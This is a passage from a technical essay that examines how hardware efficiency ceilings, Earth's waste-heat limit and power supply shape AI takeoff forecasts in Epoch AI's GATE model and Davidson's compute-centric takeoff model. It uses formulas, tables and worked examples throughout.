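| Headroom | Hard cap, after 2 years | GATE's rule, after 2 years | Hard cap, after 5 years | GATE's rule, after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

With a hard cap, a forecaster who cares only about the first two years can ignore the dispute over whether the headroom is three orders of magnitude or seven. Under GATE's rule, the dispute makes a modest difference in those years. After five years, the dispute matters more under the hard cap. Moving the ceiling from three to seven orders of magnitude adds 3.0 orders of magnitude to the gain under a hard cap but only 1.4 under GATE's rule. With seven orders of magnitude of headroom, the hard cap hasn't taken effect by then, while GATE's rule has removed two orders of magnitude of progress.

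This simplification leaves out feedback and ideas getting harder to find. Ideas getting harder to find would slow chip progress under every rule. Feedback would probably widen the gap between the rules, since slower chip progress would delay the automation that speeds up research. How much this changes the length of takeoff depends on the rest of the model.

At the ordinary pace of 27.5% a year, everything in the example takes ten times as long. Over ten years, the hard cap would give a gain of 1.2 orders of magnitude and GATE's rule 1.1. Over 20 years, the gains would be 2.4 and 1.9. So the choice of rule matters little for a forecast of the next decade unless AI greatly accelerates chip research.

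Even a hard cap on new chips would slow the growth of total computation only gradually. In GATE, better hardware improves only newly bought machines, whereas better algorithms improve every existing machine at once. Suppose companies spend the same amount on chips every year, and new chips hit a hard cap after improving at the pace in the example. Most installed chips would then still be far worse than the new ones. With GATE's depreciation rate, replacing old machines would alone more than triple total computation in the following year and eventually increase it about tenfold.

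A loss of hardware progress could also matter more than these figures suggest. The FTM multiplies hardware by software efficiency, so chips that are 1.5 orders of magnitude worse give 1.5 orders of magnitude less effective compute. A reviewer of Davidson's work argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that better algorithms can also make each additional order of magnitude of computation more valuable. The evidence is a comparison of transformers, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in computation for a transformer matched about a 15-fold increase for an LSTM. Measured in LSTM terms, a hardware gap of 1.5 orders of magnitude becomes a gap of about 1.8. This is only one comparison, but the reviewer expects more advances of the same kind.

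### Counting diminishing returns twice

The energy efficiency of GPUs improved at a fairly steady rate for about 15 years up to 2023. This might suggest a hard cap, because the rate should have fallen over that period if progress slows as chips approach the ceiling.

But companies were also spending more on research, which could have hidden a slowdown. Davidson estimates that cumulative research a little more than doubled as GPUs improved between 2006 and 2022. A steady growth rate despite rising research effort means that each unit of research was achieving less. GATE attributes the entire decline to ideas getting harder to find and uses it to set φ. It then multiplies by a ceiling factor that lowers growth again.

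This counts physical limits twice if ideas were getting harder to find partly because engineers were running into those limits, which may be the case. The ceiling factor already represents them.

A rough calculation suggests that the overlap could be large. If hardware efficiency grew at 27.5% a year from 2006 to 2022, it rose by 1.9 orders of magnitude. With GATE's ceiling, the headroom would have been about 7.3 orders of magnitude in 2006 and 5.4 in 2022. A rule that makes the growth rate proportional to headroom would have lowered that rate by 26% over those years. GATE's value of φ implies that ideas getting harder to find lowered it by 29%. The ceiling alone could therefore explain about nine tenths of the decline attributed to φ in GATE.

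If growth is proportional to the remaining headroom after 2025, it's hard to see why it wouldn't have been before, since the physics of chips didn't change that year. Epoch AI could reply that the ceiling factor equals 1 at the start of 2025 and has no effect before then, but 2025 is just the year the simulation begins.

A modeller who believes GATE's rule should therefore fit φ and the ceiling factor to the historical data together, to avoid the double counting. On the figures above, φ would fall from 0.077 to about 0.008. Halfway to the ceiling, with constant spending, chips would then improve at 48% of their initial rate, compared with 32% under GATE's default.

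We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because both predict nearly the same slowdown over the period we can observe. They diverge only later. After four of the five orders of magnitude, φ reduces the growth rate to about half its original value, while the ceiling factor reduces it to a fifth. If easy ideas ran out for reasons unrelated to physical limits, then φ is correct and multiplying by a ceiling factor is legitimate. Dropping the ceiling and keeping φ wouldn't solve the problem, because φ alone lets chips improve forever.

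A limit that takes effect only near the ceiling mostly avoids the objection. The Direct Approach's smooth limit would have had almost no effect between 2006 and 2022, when chips were several orders of magnitude below the ceiling. The modeller could then attribute the historical decline to φ without counting it twice.

### Limits that arrive one at a time

The main argument for a gradual ceiling is that engineers have many separate ways to improve chips, and each runs out at a different time. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, which saved a lot of energy. Leakage then made it hard to lower the voltage further, so designers added more cores, and later tensor cores and number formats with fewer bits. Progress gets harder to sustain as each source runs out, but designers have so far found others.

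GATE's headroom has four parts: a fall in chip costs until only electricity matters (0.8 orders of magnitude), cheaper electricity (1.0), better energy efficiency at a fixed precision (2.3) and a switch to 4-bit numbers (1.2). Suppose each contributes a quarter of the progress in the worked example until it reaches its own hard cap. Progress then continues at full speed for 2.7 years. By that point, the total gain is 3.2 orders of magnitude and chip costs can fall no further. Growth then slows in steps as each of the other three parts reaches its cap.

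After five years, the total gain is 4.5 orders of magnitude. With the same headroom, a single hard cap would give 5.3 and GATE's rule 3.6. The result would be closer to the hard cap if researchers could move from an exhausted source to the remaining ones without losing speed, and closer to GATE's rule if the easiest sources ran out very early. Precision might be one of the easy sources that run out early, since Nvidia already sells chips with 4-bit circuits.

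Ho and colleagues suggest that if chips are close to their fundamental limits, returns to research on CMOS may diminish rapidly in the near future. That fits a ceiling with a fairly sharp bend better than one that slows progress evenly over five orders of magnitude. But they estimate that energy efficiency at 16 bits can still improve by around two orders of magnitude, so under a rule like the Direct Approach's smooth limit, the bend would still be some way off.

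On balance, a rule between GATE's and a hard cap is easiest to defend. GATE's rule is useful as a cautious case, particularly for someone who expects most of the separate limits to arrive early. A hard cap is useful as an optimistic case, because it assumes that progress doesn't slow until all its sources run out at once.

### When a new technology raises the ceiling

All of these rules use a fixed ceiling. GATE's ceiling is for CMOS, and other hardware, such as reversible computers, might have a much higher one. A modeller can allow for this by raising the ceiling, but doing so has a strange consequence under GATE's rule.

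Suppose chips have gained four of their five orders of magnitude, so the ceiling factor is 0.2. A new technology then raises the ceiling by two orders of magnitude. The factor jumps to 3/7, or 0.43, and growth more than doubles immediately. In practice, a new kind of hardware usually starts out worse than the mature technology it might replace, and companies need years to learn how to make it.

Raising the ceiling from the beginning is no better. If the ceiling were 1e27 FLOP per year per dollar, roughly what Forethought's estimate for computers that erase information implies, GATE would start with nine orders of magnitude of headroom. Once hardware efficiency had improved tenfold, it would be growing at 89% of its unlimited rate, instead of 80% under the lower ceiling. Ordinary CMOS chips would therefore improve faster in the model's 2030s because a completely different kind of computer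 might be possible later.

A hard cap doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't affect progress until hardware reaches it. But a hard cap at the CMOS limit then stops progress completely, even if AI is by that point doing enormous amounts of research on alternatives.

A better model would give each technology its own starting efficiency, ceiling and research budget, and let buyers switch when the new one becomes cheaper to use. Progress in CMOS could slow as it approached its limit while research on the alternative continued. The modeller would have to estimate when the alternative will become competitive, which nobody can yet do with much confidence.

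Without such a model, the CMOS ceiling is a reasonable choice for the years before full automation, when companies will mostly be buying improved versions of current chips. It becomes less reliable after that. If AI does decades' worth of hardware research in a few years of a simulation but never gets past the limits of CMOS, the simulation assumes that none of this research produces a successor to CMOS.

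## Limiting the total amount of computation

After chips reach their efficiency ceiling, the total amount of computation can still grow, because a richer economy can buy more chips. If companies spent a tenth of 2024 world output, about $11 trillion, on chips every year at *GATE*'s default ceiling, their stock of chips would grow until each year's purchases only replaced the chips that broke. They would then have enough hardware for about 3.7e36 FLOP a year. If the economy became ten times as large and they spent the same share of it, they would have enough for ten times as much computation.

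*GATE* therefore also limits how many operations all the world's computers can perform in a year. The default limit is 2e38 FLOP. At the efficiency ceiling, maintaining enough hardware to reach this limit would cost about $600 trillion a year, more than five times world output in 2024.

### How GATE derives the limit

The Earth can lose the heat from computers only by radiating it into space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

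P = σ × A × T⁴

A is the surface area, T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a constant (5.67e-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power). If people release more heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat away.

Epoch AI estimates that the Earth radiates about 5e24 joules a year and assumes that computing can use energy equal to 1% of that. Multiplying by the estimated efficiency limit for conventional chips gives:

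5e22 joules per year × 4e15 FLOP/J = 2e38 FLOP per year

The appendix uses 5e15 FLOP/J instead, which gives a limit of 2.5e38 before rounding. Both efficiency figures are for 4-bit operations. With GATE's figure of 3e14 FLOP/J for 16-bit operations, the limit would be 1.5e37.

GATE's figure of 5e24 joules doesn't quite follow from the inputs in its footnote. A perfect radiator the size of the Earth at 300 kelvin would emit about 7.4e24 joules a year. The Earth emits about 3.9e24 joules a year into space, because its atmosphere traps some of the surface heat. GATE's figure is within a factor of two of both, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

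### What the 1% means

GATE's allowance for computing, 5e22 joules a year, is about 3.1 watts per square metre over the whole surface of the Earth. It is 100 times GATE's figure for present world energy use, 5e20 joules a year. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure of 6e20 joules a year for the heat people release directly, which would make the multiple about 83. The same paper estimates that the planet is gaining heat 36 times as fast as people release it, mainly because greenhouse gases trap sunlight. GATE's allowance is more than twice this gain.

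*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates that 1.2e16 watts of direct heating would warm the Earth by 7°C. Scaling this down proportionally gives a rough estimate of a little under 1°C of warming for GATE's allowance of about 1.6e15 watts. The real warming would probably be greater, because the calculation holds the greenhouse effect constant, whereas warmer air contains more water vapour, which traps more heat.

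GATE gives no argument for choosing 1%. The right share depends on how much warming people would accept, which physics can't determine. Accepting 7°C would raise the limit about eightfold, and accepting 12°C would raise it about 14-fold. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) looks for an extreme limit, the point at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The paper notes that efficiency can't remove such a limit on energy use. However, efficiency determines how much computation is possible within it.

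The heat limit also depends on the source of the energy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) treats waste heat as roughly equal to energy use, but notes that wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no heat directly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes a similar point about solar power, which uses energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. The limit therefore applies mainly to computing powered by fossil fuels or nuclear energy, including fusion.

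Solar power is limited by the area it needs. If panels receive an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and convert 20% of it, supplying 1.6e15 watts would take about 40 million square kilometres of panels, or more than a quarter of the Earth's land. Dark panels also absorb more sunlight than pale desert, so they would still add some heat.

### The range

Users can set the limit anywhere from 8.6e34 to 5e41 FLOP per year, a range of almost seven orders of magnitude.

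| | Energy for computing (joules per year) | Efficiency (FLOP/J) | Limit (FLOP per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 5e20 (present world energy use) | 1.6e14 | 8.6e34 |
| Default | 5e22 (1% of the heat the Earth radiates) | 4e15 | 2e38 |
| High end | 5e24 (all of the heat the Earth radiates) | 1e17 | 5e41 |

The low and high ends of the range use efficiencies two standard deviations below and above the central estimate. Multiplying the low-end inputs gives 8e34, slightly less than the figure GATE lists. Energy accounts for four orders of magnitude of the range, and efficiency accounts for 2.8.

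The low end describes a world where energy production never grows and computers use all of it. It isn't really a heat limit, since the Earth already sheds that much heat from human activity. The high end isn't plausible for an inhabited planet. If the energy came from fusion, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, and its average temperature would rise from about 15°C to almost 70°C, even with no change in the greenhouse effect. If the energy came from sunlight, computers would need nearly all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

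### How the limit takes effect

GATE doesn't stop companies from buying chips beyond the limit. It reduces how much of the hardware they can use:

usable computation = Q ÷ (Q/C + 1)

Q is the amount of computation the world's chips could perform in a year, and C is the limit. When Q is much smaller than C, the denominator is close to 1 and nearly all the hardware is usable. When Q equals C, the denominator is 2, so only half the hardware is usable.

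| Stock of hardware, as a multiple of the limit | Share of the stock that is usable | Usable computation, as a share of the limit | Share of an extra chip's output that adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 1% |

On a logarithmic scale, the heat limit takes effect much more abruptly than GATE's ceiling on hardware efficiency, which slows progress from the start. The heat limit reduces the stock by less than a tenth until hardware is within an order of magnitude of the limit.

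The formula is still stricter than the heat argument requires. When the stock equals the limit, running every chip would use exactly the permitted energy, but GATE leaves half of them unusable. An extra chip at that point adds only a quarter of its normal output. GATE's planner can foresee this, so it would probably stop expanding the stock before reaching 2e38.

Better software could still raise effective compute to 2e42 a year, since GATE's default maximum for software makes each operation worth 10,000 of today's.

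### How far away the limit is

GATE starts its simulations with 1e28 FLOP per year for running AI, ten orders of magnitude below the limit. Epoch AI based this starting point partly on an estimate that all the world's AI hardware could perform at most 3e29 FLOP per year.

The stock of AI chips has grown since then. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. A later Epoch AI text, *Largest AI Data Center*, puts sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Running continuously at the H100's rated 16-bit speed, that many would perform about 6e29 FLOP a year. GATE's limit is about 300 million times as high, or 24 million times if the limit also uses 16-bit operations.

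Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach the limit in 15 to 18 years, depending on precision. This calculation gives a rough sense of how far away the limit is, but it is a poor forecast because few things triple every year for that long.

GATE assumes that replacing a worker on the hardest tasks takes about 1e24 FLOP a year. Even without any improvement in software, 2e38 would be enough for 200 trillion AI workers, or about 55,000 for every human worker today. By the time computation reached that level, AI would almost certainly have automated every task it could. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that GATE is likely to make poor predictions near and after full automation, so the heat limit mostly affects the least reliable part of a simulation.

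### When chips are less efficient than the limit assumes

The default limit assumes that every chip already works at the maximum efficiency of conventional technology. Less efficient chips produce more heat for the same work, so the permitted energy allows less computation. The table shows how much less, and compares the remaining computation with what computers could do if they used all the energy the world uses now.

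| Chips | FLOP/J | FLOP per year within GATE's heat allowance | FLOP per year with all present energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4e12 | 7e34 | 7e32 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25e12 | 1.1e35 | 1.1e33 |
| Conventional limit, 16-bit | 3e14 | 1.5e37 | 1.5e35 |
| Conventional limit, 4-bit (GATE's default) | 4e15 | 2e38 | 2e36 |

With H100s, the heat limit is 7e34, nearly 3,000 times lower than the default and slightly below the bottom of GATE's range. Cooling and other equipment also use power, which lowers the limit further. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, equivalent to an estimated 1.7 million H100s. That is about 1,100 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with 700 for the chip alone, and would lower the limit to about 4.4e34.

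A fixed limit of 2e38 is therefore too high until chips finish improving. If chips were halfway from the H100 to the 4-bit limit in orders of magnitude, the correct limit would be about 4e36, a fiftieth of the default.

At present prices, the error makes no practical difference. Using up the heat allowance would take about 2.3 trillion H100s, which at $40,000 each would cost around 800 times world output in 2024. The error could matter if chip prices fell much faster than chip efficiency rose. GATE can't represent that case properly, because it has a variable for computation per dollar but none for computation per joule. A better version would multiply the permitted energy by the average efficiency of all installed chips, which would lag behind that of the newest ones.

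### Whether the FTM has a similar limit

It is unconfirmed whether the FTM limits total computation. Davidson's formula for the largest training run has no term for heat, although the simulation could apply a limit elsewhere.

A heat limit would probably make little difference to the takeoffs he studies. One possible end point in his *Takeoff speeds report* is the year when people can run 10 billion copies of an AI that performs all cognitive tasks. The model usually reaches that point less than two years after developers first train such an AI. If each copy needs 1e15 FLOP per second, the estimate for a human brain that he cites, 10 billion copies need about 3e32 FLOP a year, which is some 600,000 times below GATE's limit and more than 200 times below the heat limit for H100s.

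### Power supply

Running those 10 billion copies on H100s would take about 7,000 gigawatts, or 45% of the world's current energy use. A shortage of power plants might prevent this, but heat wouldn't.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses. World energy use averages about 16,000 gigawatts, and GATE's heat limit is about 1.6 million. World energy production would have to grow about 100-fold before computing could reach that limit, which would take around 230 years at 2% annual growth or 25 years at 20%. Even at GATE's assumed price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, electricity at the limit would cost about $139 trillion a year, more than the world's total economic output in 2024.

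Power would therefore constrain computing long before heat did. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* lists power availability first among four possible constraints on larger training runs, followed by chip manufacturing, data and delays within the computation. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. If the power that all AI chips use tripled every year, it would match present world energy use in less than seven years.

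How soon power becomes a problem depends heavily on chip efficiency. Chips at the conventional limit for 16-bit operations could run the same 10 billion copies on about 33 gigawatts, roughly three times what AI chips use now. Power could limit how many copies people run if AI arrives before chips have improved much, but it may hardly matter at this scale if chips come close to their limit first. Unlike the heat limit, a power shortage is temporary, since people can build more power plants.

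GATE has no separate limit for power. The nearest thing is its adjustment cost, which makes hardware more expensive when companies expand quickly. With the default settings, adding chips at a rate of half the existing stock per year costs 3.75 times as much as it would without this penalty. But the penalty depends only on the percentage added, so the multiple is the same whether the existing chips use 10 gigawatts or 10 million gigawatts. To represent a power shortage, a modeller would need a cost that rises with the total energy computers use, and a limit on how fast society can build power plants.

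## Testing whether takeoff speed depends on the ceiling

No published run of the FTM or GATE has been confirmed to change only the hardware ceiling. The *Takeoff speeds report* comes closest. In one sentence of an appendix, it claims, without giving figures, that a physical limit of at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar doesn't significantly affect the FTM's results.

That threshold is high. Davidson counts the operations chips could perform in a year of continuous use. If the limit uses the same unit, 1e25 is 100 times GATE's default and equals the highest value GATE allows. If it covers a chip's whole life, it is still ten times the 1e24 FLOP per dollar on which GATE's default is based. Either way, the claim doesn't apply to the lower ceilings that follow from Ho and colleagues' energy estimate.

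According to the same appendix, returns to hardware research in the FTM fall by a fixed amount with every order of magnitude of progress and reach zero at the ceiling. The ceiling therefore slows progress from the start, as GATE's does.

The FTM's rule can be used to estimate the effect of a lower ceiling. Interpolating between the median doubling times of FLOP per dollar in Davidson's runs, and using the last one for the final year, gives about 0.8 orders of magnitude of hardware progress before a median takeoff begins and 1.75 during it. If these were the gains without a ceiling, the rule would reduce the 1.75 as follows.

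| Headroom (orders of magnitude) | Hardware gain during takeoff (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1.75 |
| 7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 |

If a ceiling of 1e25 makes no significant difference, GATE's default ceiling probably makes little difference either. A ceiling of 1e21 would take away about 0.4 orders of magnitude more than one of 1e25, which is roughly a ninth of the median FLOP gap in the Monte Carlo runs. This estimate is rough because it treats medians from different runs as a single path, and those runs may already have included a limit.

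### What the published tests varied

A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see which ones affect the results. According to *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the FTM's analysis changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their defaults. It is unconfirmed whether the hardware limit was one of the inputs changed. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists the limit among the model's "additional parameters", which suggests that Davidson didn't see it as a main driver of the results.

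Epoch AI also put four reports on the FTM's website. Two are Monte Carlo analyses, one of which uses a more aggressive distribution for the computation needed to automate everything. The third compares several scenarios. The fourth, which Epoch AI calls a "superficial" sensitivity analysis, ranks inputs by importance. It is unconfirmed whether this analysis includes the ceiling or, if so, where it ranks.

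The reviewer objects that changing one input at a time can mislead, because an input may matter much more when the others aren't at their defaults. This is a serious problem for a ceiling. If AI needs little computation, developers finish before chips get anywhere near the limit, and moving the limit changes nothing. If AI needs a great deal, the same change can decide whether they finish at all. The reviewer asks for three other measures:

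- the effect of each input averaged over many values of the others
- the joint effect of each pair of inputs
- the correlation between each input and takeoff speed across the Monte Carlo runs

The third test would take little effort because the 10,000 runs already exist, but it would provide information about the ceiling only if the ceiling varied between runs. The review includes no reply from Davidson.

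The published results show how inputs other than the ceiling affect takeoff speed. One test compares Monte Carlo analyses with different training requirements, meaning the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. A takeoff is commonly defined as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This happens in 49% of runs when the median requirement is about 1e31 FLOP, and in 74% when it is about 1e36 FLOP.

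Another test removes AI's contribution to research and economic output. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these takeoff times for the whole economy, in years.

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without AI automation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline, best-guess inputs | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium timeline, best-guess inputs | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long timeline, best-guess inputs | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
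| Medium timeline, aggressive inputs | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Medium timeline, conservative inputs | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

This loosely bounds the effect of some ceilings. If a ceiling cancelled everything AI added to hardware research but did not affect human-driven progress, AI would still speed up software and economic growth, so takeoff in the medium best-guess scenario should last between 5 and 14 years. A ceiling low enough to stop human-driven progress too could make takeoff last longer than 14 years.

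There is even less published evidence on this point for GATE, and no comparison of runs with different hardware limits has been confirmed. *GATE* presents its ceilings as a flexible way to check how robust the model's results are, and anyone can change them in the online version.

### A check with GATE's formula

Anyone can estimate the direct cost of GATE's ceiling with a calculator. With five orders of magnitude of headroom, and leaving aside the effect of ideas getting harder to find, the gain is:

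gain with ceiling = 5 × (1 − e^(−gain without ceiling / 5))

The next table applies this to three years of progress. The rows use GATE's initial growth rate, the rate it would allow if the world spent its entire output on hardware research, and ten times the initial rate.

| Growth rate of hardware efficiency without the ceiling | Gain without the ceiling | Gain with the ceiling | Cost of the ceiling |
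|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% a year | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 73% a year | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 275% a year | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

At the initial rate, the ceiling delays chip progress by about six weeks over three years. At ten times that rate, chips take 5.3 years to make the progress they would have made in three without the ceiling.

The cost rises so steeply because the ceiling factor depends on how much headroom chips have already used. While the gain is small compared with the headroom, the cost is approximately:

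cost ≈ gain² ÷ (2 × headroom)

Doubling the pace of progress therefore makes the ceiling's effect about four times as large, while doubling the headroom halves it. An error of one order of magnitude in the ceiling hardly matters in a forecast where chips improve at today's pace for a few years, but it can matter a good deal once AI does most of the research on chips.

The middle row also shows why a user could change GATE's ceiling and see almost no effect on a short takeoff. With the default returns to spending, chips never improve fast enough for the ceiling to matter much within three years. The lack of effect would be due to the low returns, so it wouldn't show that physical limits are unimportant. A fair test of the ceiling requires raising the returns as well.

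### Whether full automation is within reach

A ceiling can also prevent a takeoff from finishing. The check for this adds up the ways to increase the effective compute in the largest training run, all in orders of magnitude:

hardware headroom + algorithmic headroom + growth in spending ≥ distance to full automation

The distance is the effective compute required for full automation divided by the effective compute used in the largest training run today. If the left side is smaller, the model can't reach full automation, however long the simulation runs.

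*GATE* sets default headroom at five orders of magnitude for hardware and four for algorithms. A billion dollars' worth of chips at GATE's starting efficiency would perform 1e27 FLOP in a year, a reasonable round number for the largest training run. GATE's default requirement for full automation is unconfirmed, so this example uses Davidson's best guess of 1e36 FLOP. That is nine orders of magnitude above 1e27, which exactly equals the combined headroom from hardware and algorithms.

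That isn't quite enough by itself, because progress under GATE's rule keeps slowing and never quite reaches either ceiling. But spending can grow too. Davidson expects spending on the largest training run to level off at about 1% of world output, or roughly $1.1 trillion. That is about three orders of magnitude more than the starting $1 billion. It brings the total to 12 orders of magnitude, three more than full automation needs, so full automation is within reach.

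At GATE's starting hardware efficiency, a year-long run of 1e36 FLOP would need $1e18 of hardware, about 9,000 times the world's annual economic output. At both ceilings, it would need $1 billion.

The next table repeats the calculation for other hardware ceilings, with four orders of magnitude from algorithms and three from spending.

| Hardware ceiling (FLOP per year per dollar) | Hardware headroom | Total room for growth | Largest requirement within reach (FLOP) |
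|---|---|---|---|
| 1e21 | 3 | 10 | 1e37 |
| 1e22 | 4 | 11 | 1e38 |
| 1e23 (GATE's default) | 5 | 12 | 1e39 |
| 1e25 | 7 | 14 | 1e41 |

Every ceiling in GATE's range therefore allows a requirement of 1e36. But Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and even the highest ceiling doesn't allow some of the requirements in that range. A modeller who samples training requirements from a wide distribution will therefore get some runs in which the requirement can't be met.

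Several adjustments make full automation easier to reach. Davidson's requirement of 1e36 assumes 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures algorithmic progress from 2025. *GATE* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. Five years of progress at that rate would reduce the requirement to between 1e34 and 1e35.

AI can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation each time it does a task. GATE represents this as:

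capability = largest training run × (extra computation per task)^(1/m)

Here m is between about 1 and 2. In GATE's example, m is 2 and AI can use up to 100 times as much computation per task, so the trade is worth one order of magnitude of training. The FTM's reviewer says this trade was switched off in the version they saw, although the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer calculates that it could be worth up to about three orders of magnitude. Davidson's published summary lists the trade as a feature of his framework, so he may have switched it on in response to the review.

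The same reviewer's comparison of transformers with the older LSTM design implies that moving from 1e24 to 1e36 FLOP would be worth about 150 times as much as the FTM assumes. After three such improvements, the difference would be a factor of several million. If this is right, each order of magnitude lost to a hardware ceiling matters more, but algorithms also contribute more of the progress needed for full automation, so a low ceiling is less likely to prevent it.

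The test considers only training. Developers also need enough chips to run the AI they have trained, but Davidson found that this was rarely the bottleneck in the FTM.

### How algorithms change the effect of the hardware ceiling

*GATE* justifies its limit on algorithmic progress partly with evidence from computer science. For many standard problems, the best known algorithms can solve large inputs in a number of steps within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. Epoch AI infers that AI software probably has an upper limit too. The FTM also makes returns to software research fall steadily to zero.

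In GATE, algorithms are likely to reach their efficiency ceiling before chips do. If algorithmic efficiency kept doubling every year, it would cover the four orders of magnitude below its ceiling in 13 years. Chips would take about 42 years to cover their five. Over the first three years, the algorithmic ceiling reduces effective compute by about 0.09 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.01 for the hardware ceiling. Anyone with time to check only one of GATE's ceilings should probably check the algorithmic one.

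A simple model shows how the two ceilings interact. The largest training run starts at 1e27 FLOP in 2025. Takeoff begins when it reaches 1e32 and ends when it reaches 1e36, Davidson's best guesses for the training compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. Without limits, chips would improve by 27.5% a year and algorithms would double in efficiency every year, but both slow down according to GATE's rule. Spending grows by 22% a year, Davidson's estimate for the world's spending on computation, until it reaches a thousand times its starting level. AI doesn't speed anything up in this model, so the takeoffs are far longer than in the FTM.

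| Hardware headroom | Takeoff with algorithmic headroom of 12 | Takeoff with algorithmic headroom of 4 | Takeoff with algorithmic headroom of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 years | 16 years | 34 years |
| 5 | 11 years | 17 years | 51 years |
| 3 | 11 years | 22 years | never ends |

Forethought thinks software probably has room to improve by roughly twelve orders of magnitude. If Forethought is right, the hardware ceiling hardly matters to this takeoff. If software can improve by only two orders of magnitude, lowering the hardware headroom from seven orders of magnitude to five adds 17 years, and lowering it to three stops takeoff from finishing.

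In that last case, takeoff begins after about 17 years, but effective compute can't rise above 1e35. GATE assumes that the share of tasks AI can automate rises evenly with each order of magnitude across the FLOP gap. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI that stopped one order of magnitude short of full automation could automate around three quarters of tasks. The economy would change enormously, but that change wouldn't appear in the output of a model that records only the date of full automation.

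The stall might not be permanent, because automation also makes the economy richer. Davidson estimates that automating 75% of tasks would multiply output by 4 to 60. If developers kept spending 1% of output on the largest training run, this would add 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude to their budget. They need slightly more than one order of magnitude, so only the upper part of the range would be enough to finish takeoff. A ceiling can therefore make the result depend on a part of the model unrelated to chips, in this case how much unautomated tasks hold back the economy.

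### The runs that don't finish

Davidson reports a median takeoff of 2.9 years, and 28 years or more for the slowest 1% of runs. These percentiles cover only runs that reached full automation by 2100. A takeoff that doesn't end has no length to report, but the restriction excludes the runs in which a ceiling has its greatest effect.

In some of the excluded runs, AI may never reach 20% of tasks, so there is no takeoff to measure. In others, takeoff may begin but then stall, or continue past 2100. A low ceiling or a very high training requirement could contribute to any of these outcomes. The number of runs Davidson excluded is unconfirmed, but the percentiles he reports show how much the exclusion could matter.

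Suppose 10% of all runs started a takeoff and didn't finish it by 2100. Counting them as longer than every other takeoff would raise the median from 2.9 years to about 3.4. The 90th percentile would be unknown, because a tenth of takeoffs would have no known end. If the share were 20%, the median would be about 4.2 years. The real effect is smaller if many of the excluded runs never reached 20% automation.

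Leaving out unfinished runs can even make a lower ceiling appear to speed up takeoff. In the simple model above, five orders of magnitude of hardware headroom give takeoffs of 10.6, 17.2 and 51.1 years, depending on how much algorithms can improve, with a median of 17.2. With three orders of magnitude, the first two takeoffs lengthen to 11.2 and 22.5 years and the third never finishes. Every takeoff is longer, but the median of the two that finish falls to 16.8 years.

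Davidson's published distribution describes how long takeoff lasts if the computation turns out to be available by 2100, so it can't show that hardware limits don't matter. Estimating the probability that takeoff will finish also requires the excluded runs.

### Other inputs that change the result

How much hardware progress takeoff needs depends on how hard AI is to train. If training requirements are low, developers can cross much of the FLOP gap by using a larger share of existing chips for one training run. Davidson estimated in 2023 that this share could still rise by three to four orders of magnitude, but that the room for growth would shrink to one or two by 2030. If the gap is only two orders of magnitude, he calculates that developers could cross it in two to three years through human investment alone. Better chips would contribute only a few tenths of an order of magnitude in that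 time, so a low ceiling would make almost no difference.

High training requirements have the opposite effect. Developers run out of chips to reallocate before takeoff begins and have to rely on better hardware, better software and a larger budget. They may also have used much of the hardware headroom by then, so a ceiling that leaves plenty of room in 2025 can be close when takeoff starts in the 2050s.

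Returns to hardware research matter because they determine how quickly AI can use up the headroom. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, hardware research can feed on itself, with each doubling of chip performance coming faster than the last, if:

r × (1 − α) > 1

Here r is the return to hardware research and α is the share of research that depends on laboratory equipment and other physical capital. With r = 5.2 and Davidson's best guess of α = 0.3, the left side is 3.6, so the condition holds easily at first. But r falls as chips approach the limit, and it drops below the threshold of 1.43 once chips have used about 73% of the headroom. If the headroom is five orders of magnitude, this happens after 3.6 orders of magnitude of improvement. Improvements in hardware alone then stop accelerating, although chips could still become about 25 times better. Software or economic growth could prolong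 the acceleration.

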